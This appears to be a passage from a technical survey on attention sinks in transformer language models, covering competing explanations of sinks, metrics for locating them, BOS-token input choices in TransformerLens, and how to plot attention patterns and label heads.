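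The analysis considers the head at an ordinary character, when the feed-forward block already predicts the right probabilities. It gives the sink a score of $\alpha$ and the *M* other tokens a score of 0, so that

$$a = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + M}$$

In this model, the head's output adds directly to the scores of the possible next characters. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, because the final softmax cancels it, but any other addition makes the prediction worse. Training changes $\alpha$ and *b* in ways that reinforce each other. If *b* adds the same small amount to every score, training raises $\alpha$, which grows roughly as half the logarithm of training time. If $\alpha$ is large and fixed, training moves *b* towards such a uniform vector, which is usually much shorter than the random vector it started from.

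The equations also allow a solution without a strong sink. If training sets *b* so that $a\,b$ cancels the uneven part of $(1-a)\,c$, the loss is minimal for any $\alpha$. But the derivation assumes that the counts of the earlier characters never change. In real text, *c* varies and a fixed *b* cannot cancel it, which may be why the full model still ends up with a large $\alpha$.

Layer 24 of OLMo-7B developed similarly across training checkpoints. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the sink's score rose relative to the others, while the values of the sink tokens shrank. This matches the prediction, although the measurements come from a single short text.

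A short value does not establish a no-op, because the sink's weight is large. If *b* has length 1, *c* has length 5 and *a* is 0.9, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.9, while all the other positions together contribute one of length 0.5. The average *c* is also often much shorter than the vectors it averages, since they partly cancel. Most of these measurements compare the lengths of single values, which makes the sink's contribution look smaller than it is. The relevant comparison is between $a\,b$ and $(1-a)\,c$, or between $a\,b$ and a change in the residual stream large enough to affect the output.

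### Attending to the sink as adding a constant

If *b* is not negligible but hardly changes, the sink adds nearly the same vector whenever it has the same weight. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues divided attention outputs in the same way, putting all tokens with massive activations in the first part. *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that they found this part's contribution to be nearly identical across query positions and inputs. Sun and colleagues interpret it as an implicit bias, a learned constant for which the model has no separate parameter.

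"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" tested whether variation in the massive activations matters by editing the residual stream in the layer where these values first appear. In LLaMA2-13B, replacing them with their averages over 100 texts left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 4.88 and changed the average accuracy on five benchmarks from 71.94% to 71.92%. Setting them to zero raised perplexity to 5,729 and reduced accuracy to 37.50%.

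Replacing these values with their averages gives strong evidence that the model uses them as constants. The collapse after zeroing them is weaker evidence about *b*, because the same values also produce the sink's key. Zeroing them therefore also lowers the sink weight, and the heads write more of *c*. The damage could come from losing *b*, writing too much of *c*, or both.

"Constant bias" is also a slightly misleading name, because the sink contributes $a\,b$ and only $b$ is constant. The contribution is nearly the same at every position only in heads whose sink weight $a$ is nearly the same everywhere. In a head like the one that responds to apostrophes, the contribution disappears when the head finds a match.

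An experiment with explicit biases supports this distinction. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which each head had an extra learned key and value that every query could attend to. The massive activations disappeared, and the survey reports that the attention sink did too. The extra pair acts like a sink outside the text, contributing a fixed vector whose weight depends on the query. Ordinary GPT-2 adds a learned constant to every value and to the output of each attention block, yet it still develops sinks. So the sink must supply more than a constant, and the variable weight must be an important part of it.

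The no-op and constant-bias readings are more alike than their names suggest. If *b* is fixed, a head that attends entirely to the sink writes *b* every time. This is close to adding nothing if *b* is tiny. A larger *b* is still a default output that carries no information about the prompt, and later layers can adapt to it during training. The difference matters when an analyst removes the sink, because only a negligible *b* can be dropped without changing what later layers receive.

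### Limiting how much positions mix

The third reading is about what the small or constant output is for. Attention repeatedly replaces part of each position's vector with averages over other positions, which in a deep model or a long text could make the vectors too similar to tell tokens apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that models use sinks to slow this mixing. Their argument doesn't need *b* to be short, because a fixed *b* brings in nothing from other tokens, whatever its length. The more weight *b* has, the less the head mixes.

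They measure mixing by how much a small change to token *i* at the input affects position *j* after *L* layers. Writing $x_j^{(L)}$ for the residual stream there, they derive the bound

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{i \to j} \bar{a}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{a}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

The sum covers every route from *i* to *j*, where each layer either keeps the change at its current position or moves it to a later one. The factor $\bar{a}_{jk}$ adds up the attention weights from *j* to *k* over all heads, with an extra term when *j* and *k* are the same position. *C* limits how much any layer can enlarge a change. If every head gives the sink a weight of 0.8 and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, each move between ordinary positions has a fifth of its former weight, and a route with two such moves has one twenty-fifth. No route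 can pass through the first position, because that position never attends to later tokens.

The bound holds the attention weights fixed, so it covers a changed token's effect on the values in *c*, but not on *a* or on the weights within *c*. If the new token makes a dormant head active, the bound could leave out a large effect.

To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues made small edits to prompts for Gemma 7B, such as changing "greatest" to "best". The edits altered the representations of other tokens much more when the BOS token was removed. When prompts asked the model to add longer and longer lists of numbers, the final vectors were more spread out with the BOS token than without it, and the gap grew with length. Both results fit the theory, but removing the BOS token can also disrupt a model in other ways. In one of their own models, trained with the BOS token always first, removing it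 raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The Gemma experiments therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from mixing alone.

Their training experiments avoid this problem. They trained models of about 120 million parameters with different context lengths, each on 5 billion tokens. Models trained on 128-token contexts had almost no sinks, and models trained on longer contexts had more, although validation losses were similar. The increase in sinks with model size in the Llama 3.1 family supports the same conclusion, although models in a family differ in more than size.

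Sun and colleagues' results in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* are hard to reconcile with this explanation. In their 7-billion-parameter models, 42.1% of heads had a sink with training contexts of up to 256 tokens, 46.3% with up to 1,024 and 46.0% with up to 4,096. The effect of context length may therefore be limited to very short contexts or small models. When they computed the training loss only at positions from 2,048 to 6,144, just 5.8% of heads had a sink, but perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the standard model. Sinks should have been most needed in this setting if long contexts made them necessary.

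Sun and colleagues propose that sinks instead help heads concentrate on nearby text. The heads with sinks mostly attend to tokens close to the query, and a sink lets them ignore distant text when it isn't useful. This also limits mixing, but its purpose is to help local prediction. Based on the decomposition, a fixed sink almost certainly reduces mixing in a given head, but the evidence that models develop sinks to prevent their representations from collapsing is much weaker.

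### Whether sinks carry information

Rizwan and colleagues contrast two views of the sink, as an empty default and as a place where the model stores information for later, and point out that both predict the same measurable signature. That is true of the attention weights, but the views differ on *b*. The vector *b* must vary with the text if the sink stores information about the text, but need not if the sink is an empty default.

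A fixed BOS token under a causal mask cannot store anything about the prompt. *BOS Summary* therefore changes the mask in one layer so that the BOS token can attend to the whole prompt while the model processes it. Later tokens then read the result. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.26% with step-by-step prompting to 78.62%. With Gemma-3-12B, it rose from 72.69% to 73.88%. These gains are about as large as the reported standard deviations. The sink also weakened once its contents depended on the prompt.

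The experiment shows that later positions can use information placed at the BOS position, but not that the ordinary model stores any there. The same limit applies to one result in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which reports consistent gains from injecting information into the sink tokens of models that handle several media. It also reports that setting the largest coordinate of the sinks' keys to zero reduced attention to the sinks and made the models perform worse. Because keys affect the output through *a*, this result shows that the sink influences where attention goes, but not that its value holds information about the input.

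Most of the evidence that sinks hold content comes from models that process images. These usually have a vision encoder, which divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each, and a language model that receives those vectors as tokens. In the encoder, every patch can normally attend to every other, so a sink there can gather content from the whole image. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that sink patches drew on broad areas of the foreground or background, while other patches drew mostly on their neighbours. When decoded into words, the vectors of sink patches also matched words for the main object, such as "cat" or "person", much more often than those of other patches.

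But sinks in the encoder don't necessarily become sinks in the language model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely ignores the encoder's sinks and uses different image tokens as sinks. These tokens have large values in the same coordinates as the BOS token (1415 and 2533 in a model built on LLaMA-2 7B). Their vectors have a similarity above 0.95 across images even before the first layer, so they can hold very little about a particular image.

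The massive-activations work contradicts the information-carrying view even for vision encoders. It finds that massive activations there act as fixed biases, as do "register" tokens, extra tokens that earlier researchers added to encoders and believed to collect information about the whole image. Both views could be true if a few large coordinates stay constant while the rest of the vector describes the image. Whether a later layer can read that description would then depend on how normalisation treats the large coordinates.

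*Let ViT Speak* (2026) considers a mixed design in which image tokens attend to one another in both directions, while text tokens attend only backwards. The first image token can then receive content from the entire image and pass it to all the text, so the paper suggests that this token may carry global context. The argument is sound for that design but does not extend to a BOS token under a causal mask. The paper also cites StreamingLLM for the idea that the first tokens of a text may preserve global context. However, in StreamingLLM's experiments, replacing those tokens with newlines hardly changed perplexity, which suggests that they do not.

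In text-only models, a fixed BOS token cannot carry information about the prompt, and a delimiter with massive activations can carry little in most layers. Local sinks without massive activations are the most likely to carry it. An analyst can check a delimiter by computing *b* for it after many different texts and comparing the variation in *b* with its average.

### What models without sinks imply

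Some architectures let a head write little without a sink. In sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own score, so all the weights can be small at once. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalising the weights. This supports the view that sinks absorb attention that the softmax would otherwise force onto later tokens.

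Experiments with output gates show in more detail what the sink supplies. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, giving each head its own gate, computed from the current residual stream, reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 6.4%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. The share fell only to 31.2% when all heads shared one input-dependent gate, to 41.1% when the gate depended only on position, and to 41.3% when the gate was learned but had the same value for every input. Like the gate that worked best, the factor $1-a$ varies with the input and is separate for each head.

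The gates are also evidence against the idea that models need a constant vector from the sink. A gate can shrink a head's output but adds nothing to it, and the gated model predicted text just as well. A learned sink score also shrinks the output without adding a vector. It adds a learned term to the softmax denominator with no value attached, so *b* is exactly zero and the head writes $(1-a)\,c$.

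These designs suggest that the main function of a sink is to control how much of *c* a head writes. But in a model that already has a sink, the later layers developed with $a\,b$ in the residual stream and may depend on it, so *b* may still matter.

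## Finding the sinks and choosing the input format

An analyst has to know where a model's sinks are before deciding whether to leave them out. The first working step is therefore to list the sink positions of this model on these inputs. A list from a paper on a related model is not enough, because models in one family can differ in their delimiter sinks, and a BOS token can change the sinks of a single model. The check needs one run over a sample of the prompts under study, saving the residual stream and the attention weights at every layer:

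1. Print the tokens with their position numbers, exactly as the model receives them.
2. Compute the length (norm) of the residual stream vector at every position and layer.
3. Where a vector is unusually long, list its largest coordinates.
4. Compute the average attention weight that each position receives in each head.
5. For each layer, compute the share of heads in which this average exceeds a threshold.

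Most software counts positions from 0, so "position zero" in code is the first position.

### Vector lengths and largest coordinates

Lengths are easiest to compare after dividing each by the median length in the same layer. In Gu and colleagues' measurements of LLaMA3-8B, the first token's vector is much longer than the others from about the second block on. A single massive activation can cause this difference. For example, a vector of 4,096 values, all equal to 0.2, has a length of 12.8. Changing one value to 2,622, the largest that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B, makes the vector about 205 times as long.

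The check should cover all layers because the amplifying layer varies between models, and a late feed-forward block usually cancels the large values, so checking only the final layer could miss the sink. If the same few coordinates have nearly the same large values in every prompt, those values are massive activations. In GPT-2 small, these coordinates should include 447, which *the curious case of the bos token* traced to the attention on the BOS token.

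The measured values also depend on how the software loads the model. TransformerLens is a library for reading and editing a model's activations. According to its reference page, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, by default it centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so that each vector they write has an average of zero over its coordinates. It also merges the normalisation's learned scaling factors into the matrices that follow. Neither change affects GPT-2's predictions, but centring changes the coordinate values.

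Another default setting moves each head's value bias, $b_V$, into a single bias for the whole layer. This also leaves predictions unchanged, because a head's attention weights sum to one, so the bias adds the same vector wherever the head attends. But it removes $W_O b_V$ from the sink vector. A GPT-2 head could have a sink vector near zero under one setting and a substantial one under the other, so the loading settings should be reported with any sink vector. The newer TransformerBridge class, which TransformerLens recommends from version 3.0, keeps the original weights by default.

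### The sink metric

Vector lengths reveal only sinks with massive activations, so the analyst also has to measure attention directly. The usual metric comes from Gu and colleagues. For one head and a text of *T* tokens, it first averages the attention weight on position *k* over all queries that can attend to it:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik}$$

The head has a sink at *k* if $m_k$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The metric for the whole model is the share of such heads over *L* layers with *H* heads each:

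$$S_k = \frac{\text{number of heads with } m_k > \epsilon}{L \times H}$$

Gu and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.3$ and *T* = 64.

The following invented head mostly attends to the previous token. Each row gives the attention weights of one query.

| Query | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Key 5 | Key 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | – | – | – |
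| 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | – |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The first column adds up to 2.10, so $m_1$ = 2.10/6 = 0.35. With a threshold of 0.3, the metric classifies this head as having a sink at the first position, even though no query after the second gives that position more than 0.10. Almost all of the total comes from the first two queries. The first can attend only to itself, and the second attends to the first token because that is the previous token.

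### Correcting for early queries

Early queries inflate the average because they can attend to only a few positions. Even a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first position a weight of 1 from the first query, 1/2 from the second and 1/3 from the third. The table shows this head's average.

| Tokens in the text | $m_1$ over all queries | $m_1$ over the second half of the queries |
|---|---|---|
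| 8 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 256 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In a text of nine tokens or fewer, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens exceeds the sink threshold of 0.3. This matters for circuit analysis, where prompts are often a single short sentence.

The correction is to average only over queries from some later position $i_0$ on:

$$m_k(i_0) = \frac{1}{T-i_0+1}\sum_{i=i_0}^{T} a_{ik}$$

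In the example, starting at the fourth query gives $m_1(4)$ = 0.20/3 = 0.07, so the head no longer counts. A head in which every later query gives 0.8 of its attention to the first position would still average 0.8. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* made this kind of restriction by averaging over the second half of each input.

Late positions have a similar problem because only a few queries, all nearby, can attend to them. In the example, $m_4$ is 0.33 and $m_5$ is 0.38, both above the threshold, only because the head attends to the previous token. Tests of a later position *k* should therefore set $i_0$ well after *k*.

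The threshold is largely a convention. Gu and colleagues found that the metric tends to fall as texts get longer, especially with a high threshold. They chose 0.3 because it was fairly strict without being very sensitive to length, and they recommended using a fixed text length for comparisons. Kiya and colleagues found the same trends in their experiments with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) also uses 0.3 in adapting the metric to Mamba, an architecture without softmax attention.

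The percentage of heads reported as having a sink varies greatly with the threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B with a BOS token, Peng and colleagues report a sink in 93.69% of heads at a threshold of 0.3, while Barbero and colleagues report 45.97% at 0.8. The prompts also differed, but most of this gap probably comes from the threshold. A reported sink rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold, the text length and the range of queries.

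An average over all layers can also hide where the sinks are. Peng and colleagues cite work on models that alternate between full attention and sliding-window attention, in which only the full-attention layers had a first-position sink. Reporting the share for each layer would show which layers have sinks.

### Which texts to measure

The kind of text usually has little effect on the sink at the first position. Gu and colleagues found negligible differences across 17 domains of a standard training dataset. Sequences of random tokens reduced the sink metric from 92.47% to 90.13% in LLaMA2-7B, but from 97.49% to 75.21% in Mistral-7B. Chat versions of the LLaMA models were within about a percentage point of the base versions, while Mistral's fell to 88.34%.

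Individual heads can change much more. The blog post *Attention sink* located GPT-2's induction heads using 25 random tokens repeated once, with a BOS token in front. On ordinary text, the same heads gave most of their attention to the first token. An analyst who measured sink weight only on the repeated sequence would have missed this. The sample should therefore include the prompts used in the analysis and some ordinary text for comparison.

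### Whether to prepend a BOS token

In many models, both the first position and the BOS token can produce a sink, so adding or removing the BOS token can change which positions are sinks. Models also differ in whether they were trained with a BOS token. According to Peng and colleagues, Llama and Mistral models use one at the start of every sequence, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. According to TransformerLens, GPT-2 was trained without a BOS token and OPT was trained with one.

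TransformerLens adds a BOS token by default, even for models trained without one. According to its documentation, heads often use the first position as a resting position and so lose information from the token there. Adding a BOS token keeps the first word of the text out of that position, and the developers report that this seems to give better results in practice. The analyst can override the default, and it is already off for some models, such as BLOOM. The setting applies only to text input, so the library doesn't add a BOS token if the analyst passes token IDs instead.

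The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) shows how the library handles different tokenizers. It encodes an empty string to check whether the tokenizer adds a token automatically, then adds or removes a BOS token to match the chosen setting. If the tokenizer has no BOS token, the library uses the end-of-sequence (EOS) token instead. The library loads the tokenizers of OLMo, Qwen3 and Phi models with automatic BOS turned off, but its own default can still add the token. A Qwen3 prompt may therefore start with a token that did not normally appear there in the model's training data.

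Training data complicates the choice further. Gu and colleagues describe how developers usually pack documents together, with EOS tokens and sometimes BOS tokens between them, and cut the result into chunks of equal length. A chunk can start in the middle of a sentence, so a model whose training data contained BOS tokens may often have had some other token in the first position.

Barbero and colleagues trained small models in different ways to test how packing affects the sink. When every training sequence started with a BOS token, the sink metric was about 91%. A model trained this way can come to depend completely on that token. Dropping it at inference removed the sink and caused the large rise in loss described earlier, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. A model trained without a BOS token still formed a sink at the first token, but it was weaker.

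Removing the BOS token does much less harm in some released models. In Peng and colleagues' tests on texts of up to 64 tokens, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss from 2.66 to 2.79. Mistral-7B-v0.3's loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, although almost all of its sinks disappeared. Sliding-window attention can't be the only cause of such dependence on the BOS token, because Barbero and colleagues' model became just as dependent with ordinary causal attention.

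The Mistral result also shows that a normal loss doesn't guarantee normal attention patterns. The safest input format is the one the model was trained on, or the one people use in practice if the analysis is about that use. For a model trained without a BOS token, the analyst can run the main measurements with and without one. If the conclusions differ, both results belong in the report.

### A task token in the first position

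Without a BOS token, heads use the first word of the prompt as a sink. In "Mary and John went to the shop", this word is a name that the task may depend on. From the middle layers on, the vector at the first position is nearly the same whatever the token is, so later heads can read little about the name from that position.

*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* shows how much a BOS token can change the output of a two-layer attention-only model. The input contains [A][B] and later [A] again, so an induction head should predict [B]. With a BOS token before the first [A], the model gave [B] an average probability of 0.055. When the sequence started directly with [A], the probability was 0.0000072, about 7,600 times lower. The induction head's attention pattern also changed. An analyst who used only inputs without BOS might conclude that the model has no working induction circuit.

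The author suggests that the model probably fails because it was trained with a BOS token, but does not determine which head fails. Removing the BOS token also moves [A] to the first position, so the experiment changes two things at once. Testing a sequence with one unrelated token before [A] and no BOS token would separate them. If the model then predicts [B] again, the problem is the position of [A]; if not, the model needs the BOS token itself. The result comes from a very small model, so larger ones may fail less badly, but the precaution adds only one token to the input.

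### Adding the BOS token twice

A prompt can end up with two BOS tokens if, for example, a program writes the token into the text and the tokenizer adds another. In a model that uses RoPE, the two positions start with identical residual stream vectors. At the second position, each attention head averages two identical values, so it writes the same vector as at the first. The feed-forward block then receives the same input at both positions, and the same is true in every later layer. Both positions therefore acquire massive activations and act as sinks.

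In the earlier example with 100 keys, suppose that a second sink also has a score of 6. The sinks' total share of the attention rises from 0.77 to 0.87, and the weak match's weight falls from 0.04 to 0.02. A strong match's weight would fall from 0.86 to 0.77. For the gate $1-a$, two equal sinks act like one sink with a score log 2 (about 0.69) higher. In a real model, the two scores would be similar but not equal, because the rotary angles differ slightly between the two positions.

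Gu and colleagues tested inputs made of one repeated token. The sink metric at the first position fell to zero in their Mistral and LLaMA models because all positions had massive activations and shared the attention. In GPT2-XL it was still 62.28%, because the model's learned position embeddings keep the positions distinct.

A duplicate BOS token is easy to miss because the model still works. Peng and colleagues found that a second BOS token raised the loss only from 2.66 to 2.68 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.22 to 3.27 in Llama-3.2-1B. With eight copies, the loss reached 2.93 and 3.92, respectively. Printing the tokens reveals the duplicate.

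A related error is to tokenize a prompt in two parts and then join them. The default adds a BOS token to each part, so the second one ends up in the middle of the prompt. It may create a new sink there, as happened when Kiya and colleagues moved the BOS token to position 16. The TransformerLens documentation warns against this, and also against leaving the BOS setting on when searching for a word's position in a fragment. That makes the position one too high, so a patching experiment that used it would edit the wrong token.

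### Finding delimiter sinks

Some analyses drop position zero. This misses delimiter sinks, such as the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B. It can also miss the BOS token when prompts of different lengths are left-padded to form a batch, because position zero in the shorter prompts is then a padding token and the BOS token comes later.

The main sink can also move away from the first position. When Gu and colleagues trained a small model with random tokens in the first two positions of every training sequence, 14.08% of heads had a sink at the second position and only 1.98% at the first. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) initially assumed that the first position was the sink in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, but that position received the most attention less than 0.1% of the time. Intervening on it did not reduce image quality, but that result alone provides no evidence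 about the real sinks.

A better method is to compute $m_k(i_0)$ for every position *k*, with $i_0$ well after *k*, and sort the positions by this average. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks tokens in a similar way, keeping the highest scores in each head regardless of the token or its position.

Delimiters occur at different positions in different prompts, so averaging by position would mix them with other tokens. Averaging by token type works better, with the first full stop kept separate from later ones because LLaMA2-7B amplifies only the first. The delimiter should also come early enough in the text that a reasonable number of queries follow it.

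A fixed cutoff can help with the sorting, but it must suit the text's length. *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes a rule that compares the total attention a token receives with the average total across all tokens, with 1,000 times the average as an example cutoff. In one head, the attention from each query sums to one, so the average total per token is one, and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the prompt. A cutoff of 1,000 therefore can't find any sink in a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Early tokens also tend to have higher totals because more queries can attend to them. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used a cutoff of 3 for 64-token sequences in language models that generate text by diffusion. This excluded at least 96% of tokens, leaving at most two or three.

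Many heads can attend to a position because the task needs the name or number there, so high attention alone doesn't make it a sink. The analyst can test a delimiter by keeping it and replacing the surrounding text with something unrelated. If the delimiter is a sink, many heads should still attend to it, whereas attention to a task-relevant token should depend on the task. Long vectors and the usual massive coordinates are further evidence of a sink, but their absence doesn't rule one out, because local sinks don't have them.

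The threshold should also apply to the sinks' combined attention. If a head gives 0.25 of its attention to the BOS token and 0.25 to a full stop, neither exceeds the threshold of 0.3, so the metric detects no sink even though the two positions receive half of the head's attention.

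## Reading attention patterns and explaining attention scores

After locating the sinks, an analyst has to decide how to show them in attention plots. A sink column that holds most of the weight leaves the rest of the plot almost blank. Removing or rescaling the column makes the other weights easier to see, but some of these adjustments discard the part of the pattern that determines how much the head writes to the residual stream.

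### Four treatments of the sink column

The analyst can keep the first-token column, hide it, or hide it and rescale the other weights to sum to one. The analyst can also multiply each weight by the length of the vector that the head would write from that position, $\|W_O v_j\|$.

Suppose a head attends only to a sink and the tokens "cat" and "sat". The sink's vector has length 0.5, and the two words' vectors each have length 5. The sink weight is 0.95 at one query and 0.55 at another. In both cases, the two words share the remaining attention in the ratio 3:2.

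| Treatment | Sink (0.95 case) | "cat" | "sat" | Sink (0.55 case) | "cat" | "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Hide | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Renormalize | – | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Weight by value length | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 1.35 | 0.90 |

Keeping the first-token column in the plot shows the actual attention weights, although 0.03 and 0.02 are hard to see next to 0.95. Hiding it loses no information, because the missing weight is one minus the sum of the remaining weights in the row. But plotting software often scales its colours to the largest value displayed, which makes a head with a maximum of 0.03 look as strong as one with a maximum of 0.27. Using the same colour scale for every head and prompt prevents this.

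Renormalizing shows which of the other tokens get the most weight. The rescaled weights define *c*, the average over the other positions in the decomposition of the head's output. They are the same at both queries, so the two plots look identical, even though the total weight on the two words rises from 0.05 to 0.45 and the head writes nine times as much of *c*. If the two queries came from a pair of prompts that differ only in the behaviour under study, an analyst reading these plots would wrongly conclude that the head does not respond to the difference.

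Renormalizing can also make a dormant head look active. If the sink weight $a$ is 0.99, the other positions share only 1% of the attention, but their renormalized pattern can be as sharp as an active head's. Printing $1-a$ beside each row of a renormalized plot solves both problems, because the original weights can be recovered from the row and $1-a$.

### Weighting by the value vector

The fourth treatment comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They argue that a large weight on a very short vector contributes little, and therefore measure

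$$\|a_{ij} W_O v_j\| = a_{ij}\,\|W_O v_j\|$$

"Attention is Not Only a Weight" compares attention weights with weighted lengths for all 144 heads of BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The weighted length is the length of the vector a head writes from a token, multiplied by the attention weight on that token. The start token, the separator token between paragraphs, commas and full stops had high attention weights, but their weighted lengths were generally small. For the separator token, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length before weighting was −0.69, so the heads tended to write shorter vectors from it where they attended to it more. The correlation was −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

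Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for the view that attention to the separator is a no-op. They also tested their measure on a German-to-English translation model, using human annotations of which source and translated words correspond. Weighted lengths recovered these pairs more accurately than attention weights did. This evidence is useful because the annotations come from outside the model.

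Value weighting fades common words such as "the" in the plot, as well as the sink column. In BERT, common words had shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length), while attention weights hardly varied with frequency.

A short sink vector can still outweigh the rest of the head's output, as it does in the example at a sink weight of 0.95. Length also doesn't capture direction. If the vectors for "cat" and "sat" pointed in opposite directions, their contributions of 1.35 and 0.90 would mostly cancel and leave 0.45. The measure also includes the head's value bias, so the plot depends on the library's loading settings.

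Value weighting is the best of the four for judging what a head writes, and the original weights are best for judging when the head turns on. Renormalized weights are useful only for identifying which token the head selects from the text.

### Labelling heads by their largest weight

When a model has hundreds of heads, analysts often label them automatically by where each head sends most of its attention. In a model with strong sinks, this gives most heads the same label. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) describes this problem in three models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward parameters for each token. The study examines checkpoints saved during each model's training.

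The test batch contained 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. In each, a random pair of tokens AB appeared among filler tokens, and A appeared again later, so an induction head should attend to B. For each head, Xu divided the attention on a target position by the average attention on the other positions and called the ratio selectivity. There were six classes of target, including induction, previous token, duplicate token and first token. Xu labeled each head with the class for which its selectivity was highest, if that selectivity exceeded 30.

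Suppose a query can attend to 256 positions, and a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the first token, 0.30 to B, the token an induction head should find, and 0.10 to everything else. If selectivity is the attention to a token divided by the average attention to the other 255 positions, it is 0.60/(0.40/255), or about 383, for the first token and 0.30/(0.70/255), or about 109, for B. The head gets the first-token label because that score is higher, even though it puts 30% of its attention on B.

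A head can also reach the selectivity threshold of 30 with little attention on the first token. With the same baseline, 10.5% is enough if the head spreads the rest evenly. The resulting shares are therefore not comparable with sink rates that use an attention-weight threshold of 0.3.

By the end of training, most heads had the first-token label. Xu gives the range as 52 to 81%, but the paper's table lists 57.8% for Pythia, 75.8% for OLMoE and 80.9% for OLMo. Xu proposes screening every head for the ability of interest, whatever its top label. A head joins the induction circuit if its induction selectivity is at least 50, even if its first-token selectivity is higher. The threshold for previous-token heads is 100. The head in the example would pass the induction screen.

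Xu does not mention a BOS token when describing the test batch, so the paper's "BOS heads" may be heads that attend to an ordinary token in the first position. This matters for one of the paper's broader claims, that the architecture prevents sink heads from forming in the first two layers. None appeared there at any checkpoint of the three models. But the Llama models with a BOS token do have sinks in their first two layers, and the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to the BOS token in the first layer. The absence of early sinks in Xu's three models may reflect the input format or their training.

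### When induction heads and sinks form

The checkpoints also show that induction appears well before sinks become widespread. In OLMo, at least three heads had passed the induction threshold after 23 billion training tokens, but it took 264 billion, 11.5 times as many, for half of all heads to become sink heads. In OLMoE, the counts were 20 billion and 419 billion, a ratio of 21. Xu describes the gap as 10 to 20 times for these two models, which were trained on the same dataset.

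The gap between induction and sinks depends on what share of heads must have sinks to count as the milestone. OLMoE had sinks in 10% of its heads by 41 billion tokens, only about twice as many tokens as induction took. In Pythia, the first three induction heads appeared at the same checkpoint where sinks reached 10% of heads, near 6 billion tokens, so we cannot tell which came first. Still, induction evidently does not require most heads to have a sink.

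Some heads changed from induction to sink behaviour during training. To test whether they still contributed to induction, Xu set the outputs of selected heads to zero and measured how often the model's top prediction was B.

| Heads set to zero | Change in accuracy when the circuit first formed | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three induction heads that became sink heads | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
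| OLMoE: one induction head that became a sink head | – | −0.3 points |
| OLMoE: one induction head that became a duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 points |

The heads that became sinks no longer mattered for this task, so their new label was accurate on this batch. The OLMoE head in the last row also lost its induction pattern (its selectivity fell from 156 to 1), but removing it still hurt performance. It now attended to the earlier copy of the current token, which is a step in finding the token that followed that copy. A screen for the induction pattern misses heads like this one, so attention patterns alone do not identify the whole circuit.

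Xu's paper is a single-author preprint with one training run per model. Final accuracy on the task was only about 4 to 5%, and removing random heads could change it by several points in a single trial, so Xu compared the final effects with those of four to eight sets of random heads from the same layers. The paper also reports ten checkpoints per model but lists eight or nine. The labelling problem doesn't depend on these weaknesses because it follows from the arithmetic, but the timing and ablation results need replication. A head that contributes nothing to induction could also still be active on other text, like the Llama 2 head that responds to code.

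### Circuit heads on the positions where they are idle

A head can belong to a circuit and still attend to the sink at most positions. Induction heads attend to the sink whenever the current token has no earlier match. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* reports that on generic text the induction heads of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama look like pure sink heads. When the input was a BOS token, a random string and an exact copy of that string, these heads put 0.84 to 0.93 of their attention on the induction target in the second copy. Previous-token heads behaved almost the same on both kinds of input, since they always have a previous token to attend to.

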